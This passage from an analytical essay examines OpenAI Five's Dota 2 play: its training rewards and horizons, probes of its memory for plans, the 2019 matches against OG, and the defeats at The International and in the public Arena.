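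OpenAI's remedy was "lane assignment". In each training game, it assigned every hero to one or more lanes at random and penalised the hero for leaving them. The penalty was 0.15 per second, equal to losing 25 gold a second, so seven seconds in the wrong lane added up to slightly more than the separate penalty for dying. According to OpenAI, the lane penalty applied only in training and ended at a random point in each game.

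In a later ablation, agents learned about as well without lane assignments, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the assignments might not have been necessary. But the ablation covered only early training at a small scale, so lane assignments may still have helped the main agent break its habit in 2018.

In June of that year, OpenAI had listed the "5-hero push" among the high-level strategies its agent had learned. Grouping can be a strategy, used when the moment is good, such as when an enemy is dead and a tower is exposed, or it can be a habit that the five heroes follow all the time. We can tell which it is from games where grouping is a bad idea.

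### How its style changed

Berner and colleagues, drawing on comments from human players, report that early in training the agent put large fights ahead of collecting resources. If it gained an early advantage, it often won in under 20 minutes. If its opponents avoided those fights, it fell behind and could not recover.

Later versions still pressed hard with group battles when they had a significant lead, but they avoided fights and collected resources when they were behind. In June 2018, the agent gave its support heroes an unusual amount of early gold and experience, which made the team's damage peak sooner, but by the end it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams commonly do.

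This change is fairly good evidence that the agent learned when to fight as well as how. A team that retreats and collects gold gives up a chance of immediate kills to be stronger later. But the evidence is based on general impressions, and Berner and colleagues warn that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously.

The final agent still played differently from people in some ways. It moved heroes between parts of the map more often, and it readily used consumable items and powerful abilities that recharge slowly, which people tend to save for a better opportunity.

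People may save these abilities too long, or the agent may have used them too soon. An agent that gives less weight to later rewards has a reason to use an ability now, even if a slightly better chance will come in five minutes. Irpan similarly questioned whether the agent's early buybacks made sense, though he thought they might have some value.

### The self-play argument

OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that OpenAI Five's training "focuses exclusively on beating other bots". Those bots were as fast as OpenAI Five, so it never earned a reward for exploiting a slow human. This seems to support the view that it beat people through better decisions, since in training it could gain an advantage only by making better decisions or executing them better.

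But a tactic can depend on precise execution even when both sides are equally precise. Suppose a team gains 3 points when a risky attack under an enemy tower succeeds and loses 2 when it fails. The attack is worth trying if it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. The success rates below are invented to show how the result changes with the opponent.

| Who attacks whom | Chance of success | Average gain |
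|---|---|---|
| The agent attacks a copy of itself | 45% | 0.25 |
| The agent attacks people | 70% | 1.5 |
| People copy the attack against other people | 35% | −0.25 |

In self-play, the agent learns this attack because it gives a slight advantage against an equal opponent. The advantage is six times as large against people who respond late or choose different targets. People who copy the attack end up at a disadvantage because they land their stuns and blows less reliably. The strategy is good mainly for a team that can execute it, but an observer who saw only the agent's matches against people might conclude that the agent had discovered a better strategy.

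Training against copies of itself could also have made the agent too cautious in some situations. If Lion can jump to an enemy hero and stun him, a copy of the agent will do it whenever it can, so the agent learns in self-play to keep its heroes out of Lion's range. A human playing Lion may be looking elsewhere. The agent would then stay back unnecessarily and miss chances that an agent trained against people would take.

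This is an inference, as OpenAI did not publish an experiment that measured either effect. A similar argument applies to strategy. Self-play did not reward the agent for exploiting human habits in choosing lanes or timing attacks, but a plan that gave it only a slight advantage against copies of itself might still have caught people unprepared.

Matches between versions of the agent are more informative than matches against humans, who react more slowly. The version that beat OG won almost every game against the version from August 2018. If the reaction delay stayed the same after July 2018, as seems likely, faster reactions cannot explain the improvement. The later version had learned something else, which could include better targeting in fights as well as better strategy.

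### How far ahead rewards counted

Reinforcement learning usually counts a later reward for less than an immediate one. OpenAI multiplied each reward by a discount, γ, for every timestep before it arrived. Berner and colleagues convert the discount into a time horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, per timestep. This corresponds to a horizon of 6,300 timesteps of 0.133 seconds each, or about 14 minutes. A reward that far away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

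OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 during the main training run. The effect on distant rewards was large:

| Horizon | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | 5 minutes away | 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 180 seconds | 72% | 19% | 4% |
| 360 seconds | 85% | 43% | 19% |
| 840 seconds | 93% | 70% | 49% |

An agent with the shortest horizon had almost no reason to give up gold now for a tower in five minutes. With the longest horizon, the tower kept more than two-thirds of its value, not counting the separate reduction for game time.

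These horizons were long for the field. OpenAI compared them by half-life, the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one, or about 0.69 times the horizon. Its June 2018 agent reached a half-life of five minutes, while the longest in the original paper on PPO, the learning method OpenAI used, was half a second.

Berner and colleagues tested whether the agent could use a longer horizon. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with different horizons, including one at 180. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. Win rates rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

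The comparison of agents with different horizons is the strongest experimental evidence that training taught the agent something about delayed benefits. All the agents had the same reaction time and interface, so those with longer horizons could not win by being faster. Berner and colleagues concluded that the agent could learn behaviour that maximised rewards 6 to 12 minutes into the future.

Part of the gain may simply be due to the longer horizon giving winning more weight relative to the next few hundred gold, since the researchers measured wins. Ten minutes before the end of a game, the reward of 5 for winning counts for only 0.18 with a horizon of 180 seconds, but for 2.2 with a horizon of 12 minutes. The system would still be learning from delayed reward, but it would not need to foresee any particular sequence of events.

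The test also used only games against another version of the agent, so it does not show how much a longer horizon helped against people. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds. Berner and colleagues list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out not to matter.

### Learning from delayed reward without looking ahead

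An agent can act as if it has a plan without working one out. OpenAI trained the network on stretches of play only 16 timesteps, or 2.1 seconds, long. The network could still learn about events minutes away because its estimates of future reward spread back from each situation to the ones before it, as did the estimates behind its draft.

Suppose that when Sniper is dead, his opponents often destroy the middle tower a minute later. Once the network has learned this, moving towards the tower raises its estimate of future reward, so training makes that movement more likely. After millions of games, the heroes start walking towards the tower at the right time, although the network may never have represented the attack as a sequence of steps.

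OpenAI stated that OpenAI Five did not use search while playing, as a chess program does when it tries out possible moves and replies before choosing one. Only its separate drafting program worked through possible choices in advance. This doesn't completely settle whether OpenAI Five planned, because a large network with memory could in principle learn to do something similar internally.

### Predicting which buildings would fall

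Raiman and colleagues looked for signs of plans in that memory. They trained small additional networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict from a hero's memory what would happen next, such as whether the hero would help destroy a given building. The building predictions did not affect how the agent played, so any information the decoders used was already in the memory.

The target for a decoder was 1 just before the event and lower at earlier times, with a horizon of two minutes. If a building would fall in one minute, the target was about 0.61, and if it would fall in two, 0.37. A high prediction therefore meant that the event was both likely and close.

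The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games and found that they could predict correctly further in advance from the memories of later versions of the agent. The researchers concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

They illustrated this with the games against OG. In the first, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later it was about to destroy them. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside OG's base, which OpenAI Five attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in OG's base, but the prediction disappeared when one of OG's heroes came to defend the tower.

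Berner and colleagues describe a similar change when two of the agent's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked a tower in the bottom lane. The predicted probability that they would destroy it rose, then fell to zero when OG's heroes chased them away. Berner and colleagues are suitably cautious in writing that the two heroes "plan perhaps to kill it".

Predicting an attack from the agent's memory does not by itself show that the agent had planned it. A spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a damaged tower can also predict an attack. The memory summarises what the network has seen, so a decoder could make the same prediction from the heroes' positions and health. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their decoders with ones given only this visible information, which would have shown how much the memory added.

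In the same study, the decoders also predicted events the agent was not planning, such as when the opposing team would destroy its buildings. These predictions kept improving until the end of training, after 56,000 versions of the network, while predictions of the agent's own attacks reached their peak accuracy after about 10,000. The decoders predicted deaths too. In one case, the predicted risk of death was high as enemies chased a hero, who then narrowly escaped. The network's memory held information about the danger without any plan for the hero to die.

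A more convincing test would be to change the memory and observe the result. The researchers could replace the part that predicts an attack on the middle tower with the corresponding part from a game in which the agent attacked the top one. If the heroes then went to the top tower, that would show that the information helped cause their choice. Neither group reports such a test.

Even on the researchers' own interpretation, 30 to 90 seconds is about the time needed to gather and attack a tower, and a game may contain dozens of such attacks. It is still much longer than a reaction, or than the six seconds over which OpenAI had, in August 2018, shown the network predicting the hero Sven's position.

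### Training on wins alone

OpenAI also trained agents without any of the shaped rewards, which removed any direct incentive to collect gold or destroy towers early. Every hero on a team received the same reward at the end, so team spirit made no difference.

In the first experiment, OpenAI trained an agent for the one-against-one game and rewarded it only for winning or losing. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that this agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stopped improving for a while partway through training. It reached a skill rating of 70, a semi-professional level, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one agent.

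Berner and colleagues later tried the same thing with five heroes on each team and a horizon of one hour. This agent reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system in which they gave random play 0 and a difference of about 8.3 points meant winning 80 per cent of games. A program with hand-written rules, which could beat beginners, scored about 100. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. (The one-against-one ratings use a different scale.)

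The agent learned to play reasonably well from a reward that often arrived more than half an hour after the decisions that earned it. It did not need a reward for kills to learn to fight as a team. Berner and colleagues were surprised by how well it did.

The agent trained only to win first learned to coordinate fights near the end of games, and played less effectively at the start. Winning a late fight often leads directly to destroying the ancient, so the reward soon follows. The value of a good opening is much harder to learn from that reward. The run therefore shows that an agent can learn from a distant reward, but the clearest skill it learned was coordinated fighting. Its rating was also too far below the final agent's to show whether an agent trained only to win would have played OG in the same style.

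### Giving up the safe lane

OpenAI's best example of strategy in actual play is the agent's habit of giving up its own safe lane to control its opponent's. OpenAI argued that the agent was sacrificing gold for control of the map, and that this supported its belief that the agent was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

This sacrifice may have reduced the team's reward less than it seemed to. The team loses gold in one lane but stops its opponents from collecting gold in another. OpenAI subtracted the opponents' average reward from each agent's own, so equal losses cancelled out immediately. The attackers could also earn a reward of 2.25 each by destroying the outer tower. An agent could therefore have learned to make the exchange without waiting many minutes for a reward.

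The choice of lane still had strategic effects, and the agent found it without copying human games. It made this choice in mirror matches, so a better line-up cannot explain it, and choosing a lane does not take fast reactions. But the team then had to hold the opponent's lane against heroes who came to defend it, and the exchange was worthwhile only if the team could win enough of those fights.

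## What decided the two games against OG?

OpenAI Five's first game against OG was close for 18 minutes, until the agent won a team fight and broke into OG's base through the middle lane. In the second game, OG was far behind after ten minutes. OpenAI Five's coordination is the best explanation for most of the decisive moments, but OG helped by accepting fights it might have avoided.

OG brought the five players who had won The International the year before: ana, Topson, Ceb, JerAx and N0tail. Player.One (2019) lists the heroes each team used.

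| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Sniper, Gyrocopter, Crystal Maiden, Death Prophet, Sven | Gyrocopter, Sven, Crystal Maiden, Witch Doctor, Viper |
| OG | Earthshaker, Witch Doctor, Viper, Shadow Fiend, Riki | Earthshaker, Sniper, Death Prophet, Slark, Lion |
| OG's first barracks fell | By about 21 minutes | At about 17 minutes |
| Length | 38:18 | 20:51 |

Barracks are buildings behind the last tower in each lane. Destroying them makes the attackers' creeps in that lane stronger, so losing them usually puts a team in serious trouble.

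### An even start to game 1

OG meant to disrupt the agent early. Topson played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in the middle lane. WIN.gg reports that Ceb used Viper to "cut" creep waves, which means killing the opponents' creeps before they reach the front of the lane.

The agent still struck first, stunning and killing one of OG's heroes within ten seconds of the start, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). A hero at the lowest level can rarely kill a healthy opponent during a single stun, so several of the agent's heroes probably attacked together. OG may also have sent a hero too far forward. Within minutes the agent posted in the game's chat that it estimated its chance of winning at 80 per cent.

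OG then had its best stretch of the match. The agent had sent Gyrocopter and Sven to play aggressively in the top lane, and Player.One reports that they suffered losses there until Crystal Maiden came to help. At about five minutes, OG killed three of the agent's heroes in close succession, and the agent's estimate of its chance of winning dropped. Berner and colleagues published a curve of this estimate for the whole game and marked only two events on it, including these deaths.

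OG's good coordination would naturally explain the three kills, since the team had picked its heroes for early ambushes. But the agent may have caused its own losses by attacking too aggressively, as it seems to have done in the top lane.

### Early buybacks

The agent used buybacks even early in the game. People seldom do this, because the wait to respawn is still short then and the gold could go towards an important item. Upcomer thought the buybacks kept up the agent's pressure on OG, and Player.One called them the turning point. Brockman tweeted during the match that in test games, too, people kept laughing at the buybacks and then losing.

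The buybacks may have been good strategy. A hero who returns a little sooner can save a tower or stop an opponent from collecting gold freely, and that may repay the cost over the next few minutes. Since December 2018, the network had decided when to buy back, rather than a programmer's rule.

It's also possible that the agent spent gold too readily and won anyway. Brockman's test games do not settle this, because a team that is much better than its opponents will usually win even if it wastes some gold. The buybacks also did not decide the game on their own. The Register describes the teams as about even in kills and gold for the first half, so the buybacks at most helped the agent stay level.

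Several reports took the buybacks as a sign that OpenAI Five preferred short-term gains. The Verge attributed this view to Brockman in an article that appears on Eloti Designs' site as *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team*. That article adds that the preference revealed a weakness in long-term planning, but the only Brockman quote it gives on the subject is his tweet about buybacks, which does not mention planning. Player.One repeated the claim, and Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* drew on The Verge, so these are probably not three independent judgements.

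Engadget also suggested that OG might have done better if the agent had not got ahead early. The first game is evidence against this, because OG was level with the agent for 18 minutes and still lost.

The pseudonymous writer gwern, who posted notes on Reddit during the match, made a more careful criticism. He wrote that OG never pushed the agent hard enough to show whether it still played badly when behind, or had just become so good early in the game that nobody could put it behind. OG's best moments in game 1 were too brief to answer that.

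### The fight at 18 minutes

By 18 minutes OG had 19 kills to the agent's 16. The Game Haus reports that OG had killed Sven and destroyed the outer tower in the top lane, and that its players then asked the agent for a new estimate of its chance of winning. Less than a minute later the agent turned a team fight around and put its chance above 95 per cent. This confused everyone, since the game had looked even.

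Berner and colleagues mark this as the second important event on the curve. The agent killed three of OG's heroes in a row, grouped its own five heroes in the middle lane and advanced. In under two minutes, it destroyed the second and third towers there and both barracks.

Coordination best explains the fight itself. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, JerAx said the agent was very good at bringing its heroes together and outnumbering its opponents. He had the impression that it tracked which enemies were visible and how long they would need to arrive. The advance that followed was a strategic choice, because it turned a brief advantage in numbers into permanent damage to OG's base. It didn't require much foresight, though, since most good teams would attack the nearest important building after killing three opponents.

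The agent didn't focus on the buildings the whole time either. Just before the second tower in the middle lane fell, a few of OG's heroes came to defend it, and most of the agent's heroes chased them a fair distance away. This may have been sensible, since defenders who are running away cannot save a tower. Creeps could also finish a tower without heroes, as the agent's had in the bottom lane half a minute after OG drove off the two heroes attacking it. But the agent's heroes may also just have gone after the nearest kill.

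Two OG players, N0tail and JerAx, later drew different lessons from the first game. "I thought we had game one for sure", N0tail said, according to The Register. He explained that OG still believed it could win the fight if it split up the agent's heroes. JerAx thought OG should not have been fighting at all. When the agent grouped all five heroes and looked confident, he said, OG should have spread out and attacked elsewhere, as it would have done against a stronger human team. He admitted that OG had at times been too confident that it could outplay the agent.

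If JerAx was right, OG's strategic mistake contributed a great deal to the loss. The agent was better at the kind of fight OG chose to take, so it did not have to out-plan OG over 18 minutes.

### Was the 95 per cent estimate right?

JerAx believed that OG's chances in the first game were much higher than the agent estimated. He pointed out that the estimate came from the agent's games against itself, and that a human team would play the position differently.

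This is a good objection, but the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It would understate OG's chances if the players could find a defence that a copy of the agent would miss, and overstate them if the position required five heroes to respond together within a fraction of a second, which a copy could do but people could not.

Berner and colleagues also had successive versions of Rerun, the agent they later trained from scratch, estimate the chances of winning in a replay of the same game. Even an early, weak version could distinguish to some extent which situations led to a win, and later versions' estimates closely matched those of the agent that had played OG, so the estimate was not peculiar to one training run. But both agents had learned from self-play, so they could misjudge human opponents in the same way.

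The curve shows that the agent already estimated that it was ahead before the fight, although OG was leading in kills. Berner and colleagues describe the change at 18 minutes as one from "good to great". The agent may have recognised an advantage that the kill count did not reflect, or its estimates may have been too high all along. We cannot tell which from its win, because even a team with a 60 per cent chance wins more often than not.

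After the announcement, the agent needed about 19 more minutes to finish the game, nearly as long as all of game 2. OG may have defended well, but JerAx also found the agent very conservative when it was winning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it always took the quickest gain. Player.One reports that OG conceded just before the 40-minute mark. But Berner and colleagues mark surrendered games in their list of matches, and this one is unmarked, so OG may have held out until its ancient was falling.

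### Narrow escapes

Some observers were more impressed by the agent's execution. The Game Haus describes a fight in which Crystal Maiden, surrounded and with less than a tenth of her health left, cast her ultimate, her strongest ability. Her teammates arrived, and the agent killed three heroes and lost one. The Game Haus credits this to "absolute numerical precision".

Coordination is at least as good an explanation, because the spell would have achieved much less if the other heroes had arrived a few seconds later. The Game Haus treats it as obvious that Crystal Maiden knew they were coming. Her copy of the network did receive their positions, but she may also have cast the spell because she was surrounded and about to die, and would have gained little by saving it. Many human players would have done the same.

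WIN.gg noticed that the agent's heroes often survived fights with very little health. Judging damage exactly would produce such escapes, and Berner and colleagues thought the agent was unusually good at this. It would also reduce narrow deaths, which spectators are less likely to remember than escapes. Without a count of both escapes and narrow deaths, the escapes are at most weak evidence of exact judgement, because a team that wins most of its fights will have more survivors anyway, some of them badly hurt.

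Irpan found OpenAI Five's reaction times more believable than before, but gwern suspected that how quickly and fluidly it reacted had surprised OG.

### Game 2

OG never came close in the second game. The Register thought the agent started more calmly than before and then began picking off OG's heroes, while WIN.gg thought it dominated from the start. Gwern wrote that OG lost towers within about ten minutes. Mike Cook, the AI researcher who had criticised the agent's earlier matches, tweeted that OpenAI Five had four of the five richest heroes by then. He called this "really bad" for OG against bots that executed so well, and thought the game was probably over.

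A team normally has two or three cores. If only one of OG's heroes was among the richest five, OG's other cores were poorer than four of the agent's heroes, and at least one of those four was probably a support.

This early lead is the strongest evidence in the match that precision mattered. Gold in the first ten minutes comes largely from last hits and small fights in the lanes, where timing and exact damage matter most. But towers and kills also bring gold, and the agent could have earned these through good coordination. Cook also noted that it used the strengths of the heroes it had picked well, and that OG did little to stop its advance.

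The draft is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two games. According to Gwern, the agent's estimated chance of winning after the second draft was about 60 per cent, lower than in game 1, yet OG lost in little more than half the time the first game took. The estimate may have been wrong about how well OG would play its heroes. N0tail said little in OG's defence except that the second game "was rough".

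The agent then used its lead to attack buildings, took its first barracks at about 17 minutes and won less than four minutes later. A team that far ahead in gold can win by attacking with all five heroes almost anywhere, so the quick finish doesn't necessarily show good strategy.

### Pressure and shared gold

JerAx thought the agent was at its best between 5 and 15 minutes into the game. He said it moved around the map so well then that it could frustrate whatever OG was trying to do and take towers at the same time. According to LiquidDota, N0tail had said that OG would be all right if the game was still level at 20 minutes, and JerAx broadly agreed.

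The pressure also made it hard for OG's players to communicate. They had to agree on a plan while under attack, whereas the agent's five copies needed no discussion. JerAx's account is first-hand evidence that this difference mattered, although strong human teams can put opponents under similar pressure.

He also described a psychological effect. When the agent attacked, he tended to assume it knew something he did not, and only later realised that the attack had not always been clever. The percentages in the chat could have encouraged such doubts. Some of the agent's success may therefore have come from OG playing less naturally than usual.

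In JerAx's account, the strongest evidence of good strategy is how OpenAI Five distributed gold. Human teams give most of their gold to their cores, which he called a habit that was not always right. OpenAI Five shared it more evenly, so all five heroes had useful items when they fought, and OG could not win by disabling just one. JerAx had long suspected that human teams distributed gold badly, and he said OpenAI Five's approach had convinced him that there were better ways to play.

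The Game Haus gives figures that support his description. At the end of the 38-minute game, the agent's richest and poorest heroes were just over 7,000 gold apart, compared with more than 18,000 for OG. Winning may explain some of the difference between the teams, since supports earn gold from successful fights. Human supports often hold back to let a core land the killing blow, but The Game Haus noticed that the agent's supports did not. This may not have been done to share gold, because killing an enemy as fast as possible would have the same effect.

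### How much had OG prepared?

OG had plenty of notice, and the rules were no surprise. In January 2019, according to WIN.gg, Brockman invited professional teams to play, and N0tail answered quickly. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register that the rules were almost identical to those used at The International the previous August.

It is unclear whether OG had practiced against the agent. Berner and colleagues' list of major matches includes no earlier games against OG. The Game Haus mentions practice games on the day before the match but does not name the opponent. In those games the agent tried sending three heroes to its safe lane. In the match it sent two heroes to each side lane and one to the middle, so OG may have prepared for the wrong opening even if it played those practice games.

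WIN.gg called OG's tactics in the first game untested. OG seems to have thought about the agent's weaknesses but to have had little or no chance to try its ideas against the agent.

It is also unclear how seriously OG took the match. Ramadani thought the players looked as if they were having fun, and Upcomer thought this probably explained their unusual play. The Reddit user atlatic complained that they kept chatting and played worse than at their previous big tournament. Glaze (2019), in *AI program beats Dota 2 World Champions*, reports that they took the defeat well, calling themselves "#TeamHuman" and promising to come back stronger. But N0tail's disappointment about game 1 suggests that they were trying to win.

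OG were the world champions, but that did not make them the best team in April 2019. Their form that season was poor. When WIN.gg previewed the match, they had failed to qualify for any of the season's major tournaments, though ana had just rejoined. Irpan noted that GosuGamers' ratings placed them about 11th in the world. Brockman told the audience that OG was "simply on another level" from the agent's earlier opponents (Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*), but he was introducing the event and had every reason to praise its guests.

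### What a 2–0 score can establish

The result did refute some low expectations. Blitz, a panelist on the broadcast, had expected the agent to play at a matchmaking rating of 4,000 at most, far below professional level. A team that weak would have had almost no chance of beating OG twice.

The size of the agent's advantage is much harder to judge from two games. An agent with only a 22 per cent chance of winning each game would win both about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22). With these two drafts, an agent no better than its opponent would have had about a 41 per cent chance of winning both games, slightly less than if the second draft had been as favourable as the first. The agent's earlier run of private wins is stronger evidence that it could beat professionals under these rules, and is why Irpan did not think the OG match was a fluke.

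The score is also consistent with N0tail's claim that OG would win at least one of five more games. If OpenAI Five had a 75 per cent chance of winning each game, OG would have about a 76 per cent chance of winning at least one, even if it learned nothing from the earlier games.

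## How did human teams beat it?

In August 2018, professional teams beat OpenAI Five by surviving its early attacks and destroying its buildings later in the game. Berner and colleagues list no later defeats by professionals. But in April 2019, 29 public teams beat the agent at least once, and one of them won ten games in a row.

### Team Secret

On 9 August 2018, four days after the Benchmark, OpenAI Five played a private best-of-three series against Team Secret, then fourth in the professional rankings. Secret surrendered the first game after 17 minutes but won the next two in 48:46 and 38:55. In a tweet reprinted by The Register, Brockman wrote that OpenAI Five had been "crushed" and had won the first game while Secret was adjusting to its style.

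The order of the results is weak evidence for this. If Secret was the better team and was going to win two of the three games anyway, its one loss would come first a third of the time. The game lengths are more suggestive, because Secret lost the first game very quickly and the next two each lasted more than twice as long, although the agent had learned nothing between games. The drafts may also have differed, but Secret's players had at least seen how the agent attacked.

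Brockman also said that OpenAI Five had lost to several non-professional teams in the week before The International. Berner and colleagues leave these games out of their table of 24 major matches, so OpenAI Five lost to people more often that summer than the table shows.

### The defeats at The International

PaiN Gaming had already been eliminated from the tournament when it played the agent on 22 August. The Register reports that three of the agent's heroes began by walking in circles, and that paiN got the first kill. About a third of the way through, the agent started winning most fights and collecting more gold. It stayed ahead in kills, but paiN took more towers. Mike Cook, whose live comments gwern collected, noted at 43 minutes that paiN was also ahead in gold. In the last fight, paiN killed all five of the agent's heroes, then destroyed the undefended ancient. The game lasted more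 than 52 minutes.

The next day, OpenAI Five played five Chinese veterans. The Wire, an Indian news site, names them as xiao8, BurNIng, rOtK, Ferrari_430 and SanSheng. Only three of them had played together on a competitive team. According to OpenAI, they had won about $1 million each in tournaments, compared with $350,000 for paiN's players. The veterans won in just under 46 minutes, after a series of team fights in which each side won some.

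OpenAI wrote that the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, but did not explain how it measured this. If it used the agent's own estimates, these came from self-play and may have been too high for games against people. Viewers could not check, because the broadcast of the paiN game did not show the estimates.

OpenAI blamed the first defeat on paiN's "high-level strategic pushes", and The Register also thought that the agent lacked the humans' long-term strategy. OpenAI Five's lead in kills supports this explanation. Because dead heroes come back and destroyed towers don't, a team can lose more heroes than its opponents and still improve its position if it takes a building each time. PaiN still had to win the last fight to reach the ancient, but by then it had more gold, which would have made that fight easier to win.

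Observers noticed several strategic mistakes. The Wire reports that the agent's heroes stayed together even when they needed to spread out, place wards and hold up opponents elsewhere. Cook saw them attack Roshan twice, once giving up part of their base for it. The agent's rewards may have encouraged this trade, because taking the Aegis gave each hero a reward of 5 and losing a tower subtracted at most 4.5. Losing barracks subtracted 6, so the trade made sense only if the agent kept its barracks. A commenter on gwern's notes wrote that the agent gave the Aegis to support heroes, who usually gain less from a second life than the heroes who do most of the damage.

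The agent also wasted strong spells. As paiN's pressure grew, Gyrocopter used a disabling spell on a single small monster, and Death Prophet cast her ultimate with no enemies nearby. A hero who wastes a spell that takes a minute or more to recharge is much weaker if the opponents attack before it is ready again.

Cook suggested that inexperience explained one such mistake, the misuse of a Refresher Shard. This item makes a hero's spells available again, but it appears only when a team kills Roshan for the third time, so the agent had probably seldom seen it in training. Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for the agent's general trouble when it was behind. Every game of self-play has a losing team, so the agent had as much practice at losing as at winning. But it lacked practice against opponents who gave up kills and took towers, because its opponents in training favored fighting,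 as it did.

The agent reacted in about 200 milliseconds in both games, faster than most people. Cook described it as bad at big decisions but "surgical" at small ones, and The Wire said its heroes coordinated flawlessly whenever they fought as a group. In August 2018, these advantages were not enough to beat strong professionals who could hold out for 40 minutes.

### Was the courier to blame?

The agent had trained with a single mortal courier for less than a week before it played paiN. OpenAI had expected the change to weaken the agent for a while, but did not believe the change had caused the defeats.

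There are signs that the agent had not adapted. According to The Wire, the agent's heroes seemed to behave as if items would still reach them wherever they were. The commenter on gwern's notes reported that paiN killed the courier a few times, although the script often made it briefly invulnerable. Cook thought the agent had become less aggressive, as one would expect from a team with fewer deliveries of healing items.

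Team Secret's two wins are the best evidence for OpenAI's view. The agent still had five invulnerable couriers in that series and lost in much the same way, after a long game. The new courier may have made the agent more likely to lose to paiN and the Chinese team, but a top team could already beat it without the new courier.

### Short wins and long defeats

The agent's wins and defeats differ greatly in the table of 24 major games. The fifth defeat is the Benchmark game in which the audience picked the agent's heroes.

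| Games | Wins | Average length of a win | Defeats | Average length of a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 7 | 22.1 minutes | 5 | 44.3 minutes |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 | 30.6 minutes | 0 | – |
| All | 19 | 27.5 minutes | 5 | 44.3 minutes |

Until the end of August 2018, the agent won every game that ended within 32 minutes and lost every game that lasted longer than 35. Berner and colleagues likewise describe an early agent that either won quickly or lost after a long game, often of more than 45 minutes.

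Surrenders exaggerate the difference in length between the agent's wins and defeats. Human teams surrendered in nine of the 19 games they lost, after 22.8 minutes on average, while the agent played all its defeats to the end. The agent's ten wins without a surrender averaged 31.7 minutes, still more than 12 minutes shorter than its average defeat.

The opponents differed too. Four of the seven early wins came in June against OpenAI's own staff and audience members, who were probably easier to beat quickly than paiN. But the three games against Team Secret show the same pattern, even though the opponents didn't change.

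The lengths may also contain errors. Three wins are listed at 31:33 and two others at 20:51, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But a ten-minute error in one game would change the average for the 19 wins by only about half a minute.

Strong teams both survive longer and win more often, so long games and defeats would go together even if the agent played equally well at every stage. The link between them therefore doesn't show that a team could beat the agent just by prolonging the game. The agent won both its games against Team Lithium in October 2018 with the line-ups from The International, although each lasted more than 48 minutes.

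Six weeks of further training had evidently made the agent better at long games, though Lithium may have been a weaker opponent than paiN. JerAx, who played against the agent for OG, also thought it had improved. He told LiquidDota that it now understood the middle of the game and judged risks better, and was willing to do more when behind.

### An opponent that could not learn

The agent learned only in training, when OpenAI adjusted the network's parameters after each batch of games. The parameters stayed fixed during a match. The network's memory let it respond to earlier events in the same game, but nothing that happened in game 1 could change how it played game 2.

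If a team noticed that the agent often sent a hero alone past a clump of trees, it could ambush him there. A human opponent would stop going that way after losing one or two heroes. The agent picked its actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so its route might vary between games, but if it had a 60 per cent chance of sending the hero past the trees in game 1, it had the same chance in the same situation in game 10. The team could therefore keep trying the ambush until it had perfected it.

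The agent did not learn during the Arena, although Packt Hub, a technology news site, claimed that it did. In the Reddit session that nadipity opened, dfarhi of OpenAI explained that the team had exported a frozen copy of the network a few days earlier. He added that even if OpenAI had included games against people in training, they would have made little difference among the millions of games the agent played against itself. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the whole Arena produced as much play as 12 minutes of training. At the project's average rate it would have been closer to an hour, but either way a series of three games would have had almost no effect.

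The agent could not discover its opponents' weaknesses. FakePsyho, a member of OpenAI's team, wrote that it "does greatly undervalue" attacking people with all five heroes, because it had only played against itself. A human team that won three fights in a row this way would probably attack that way more often.

Cook saw this inability to adapt throughout the project. The agent often amazed players who faced it for the first time, as it did Dendi in 2017, but those who played it many times found ways to beat it. Gwern likewise expected the games at The International to get harder for the agent each day, because later teams could watch the earlier matches.

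Brockman was impatient with this criticism. In April 2019 he tweeted that after the agent lost at The International, people had said it couldn't do strategy, "So we trained for longer". Now that it was losing 0.7 per cent of its games against online players, he wrote, people said it couldn't adapt. He implied that more training would answer that objection too.

He was partly right. More training can remove a weakness before anyone finds it, and a few games are then not enough to find another. SG Esports lost four games to the agent on one day in January 2019, surrendering each after 24 to 28 minutes, so anything the team learned between games did not help it much. But an agent that has trained for longer is still fixed, so it does not adapt when somebody finds a weakness. A public event with thousands of games was a much harder test of this than a short series.

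### The Arena

OpenAI opened the agent to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019 to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. Irpan had predicted that someone would find a "cheese", a simple trick that the agent could not handle. He also thought professional teams would try to beat it for the publicity, since they could keep quiet if they lost.

3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. Leaving out the 3,140 abandoned games lowers the agent's win rate from 99.4 to 99.0 per cent, which means human teams won about one game in 98 instead of one in 173. Human teams had probably already lost most of the abandoned games, so the true figure is likely in between.

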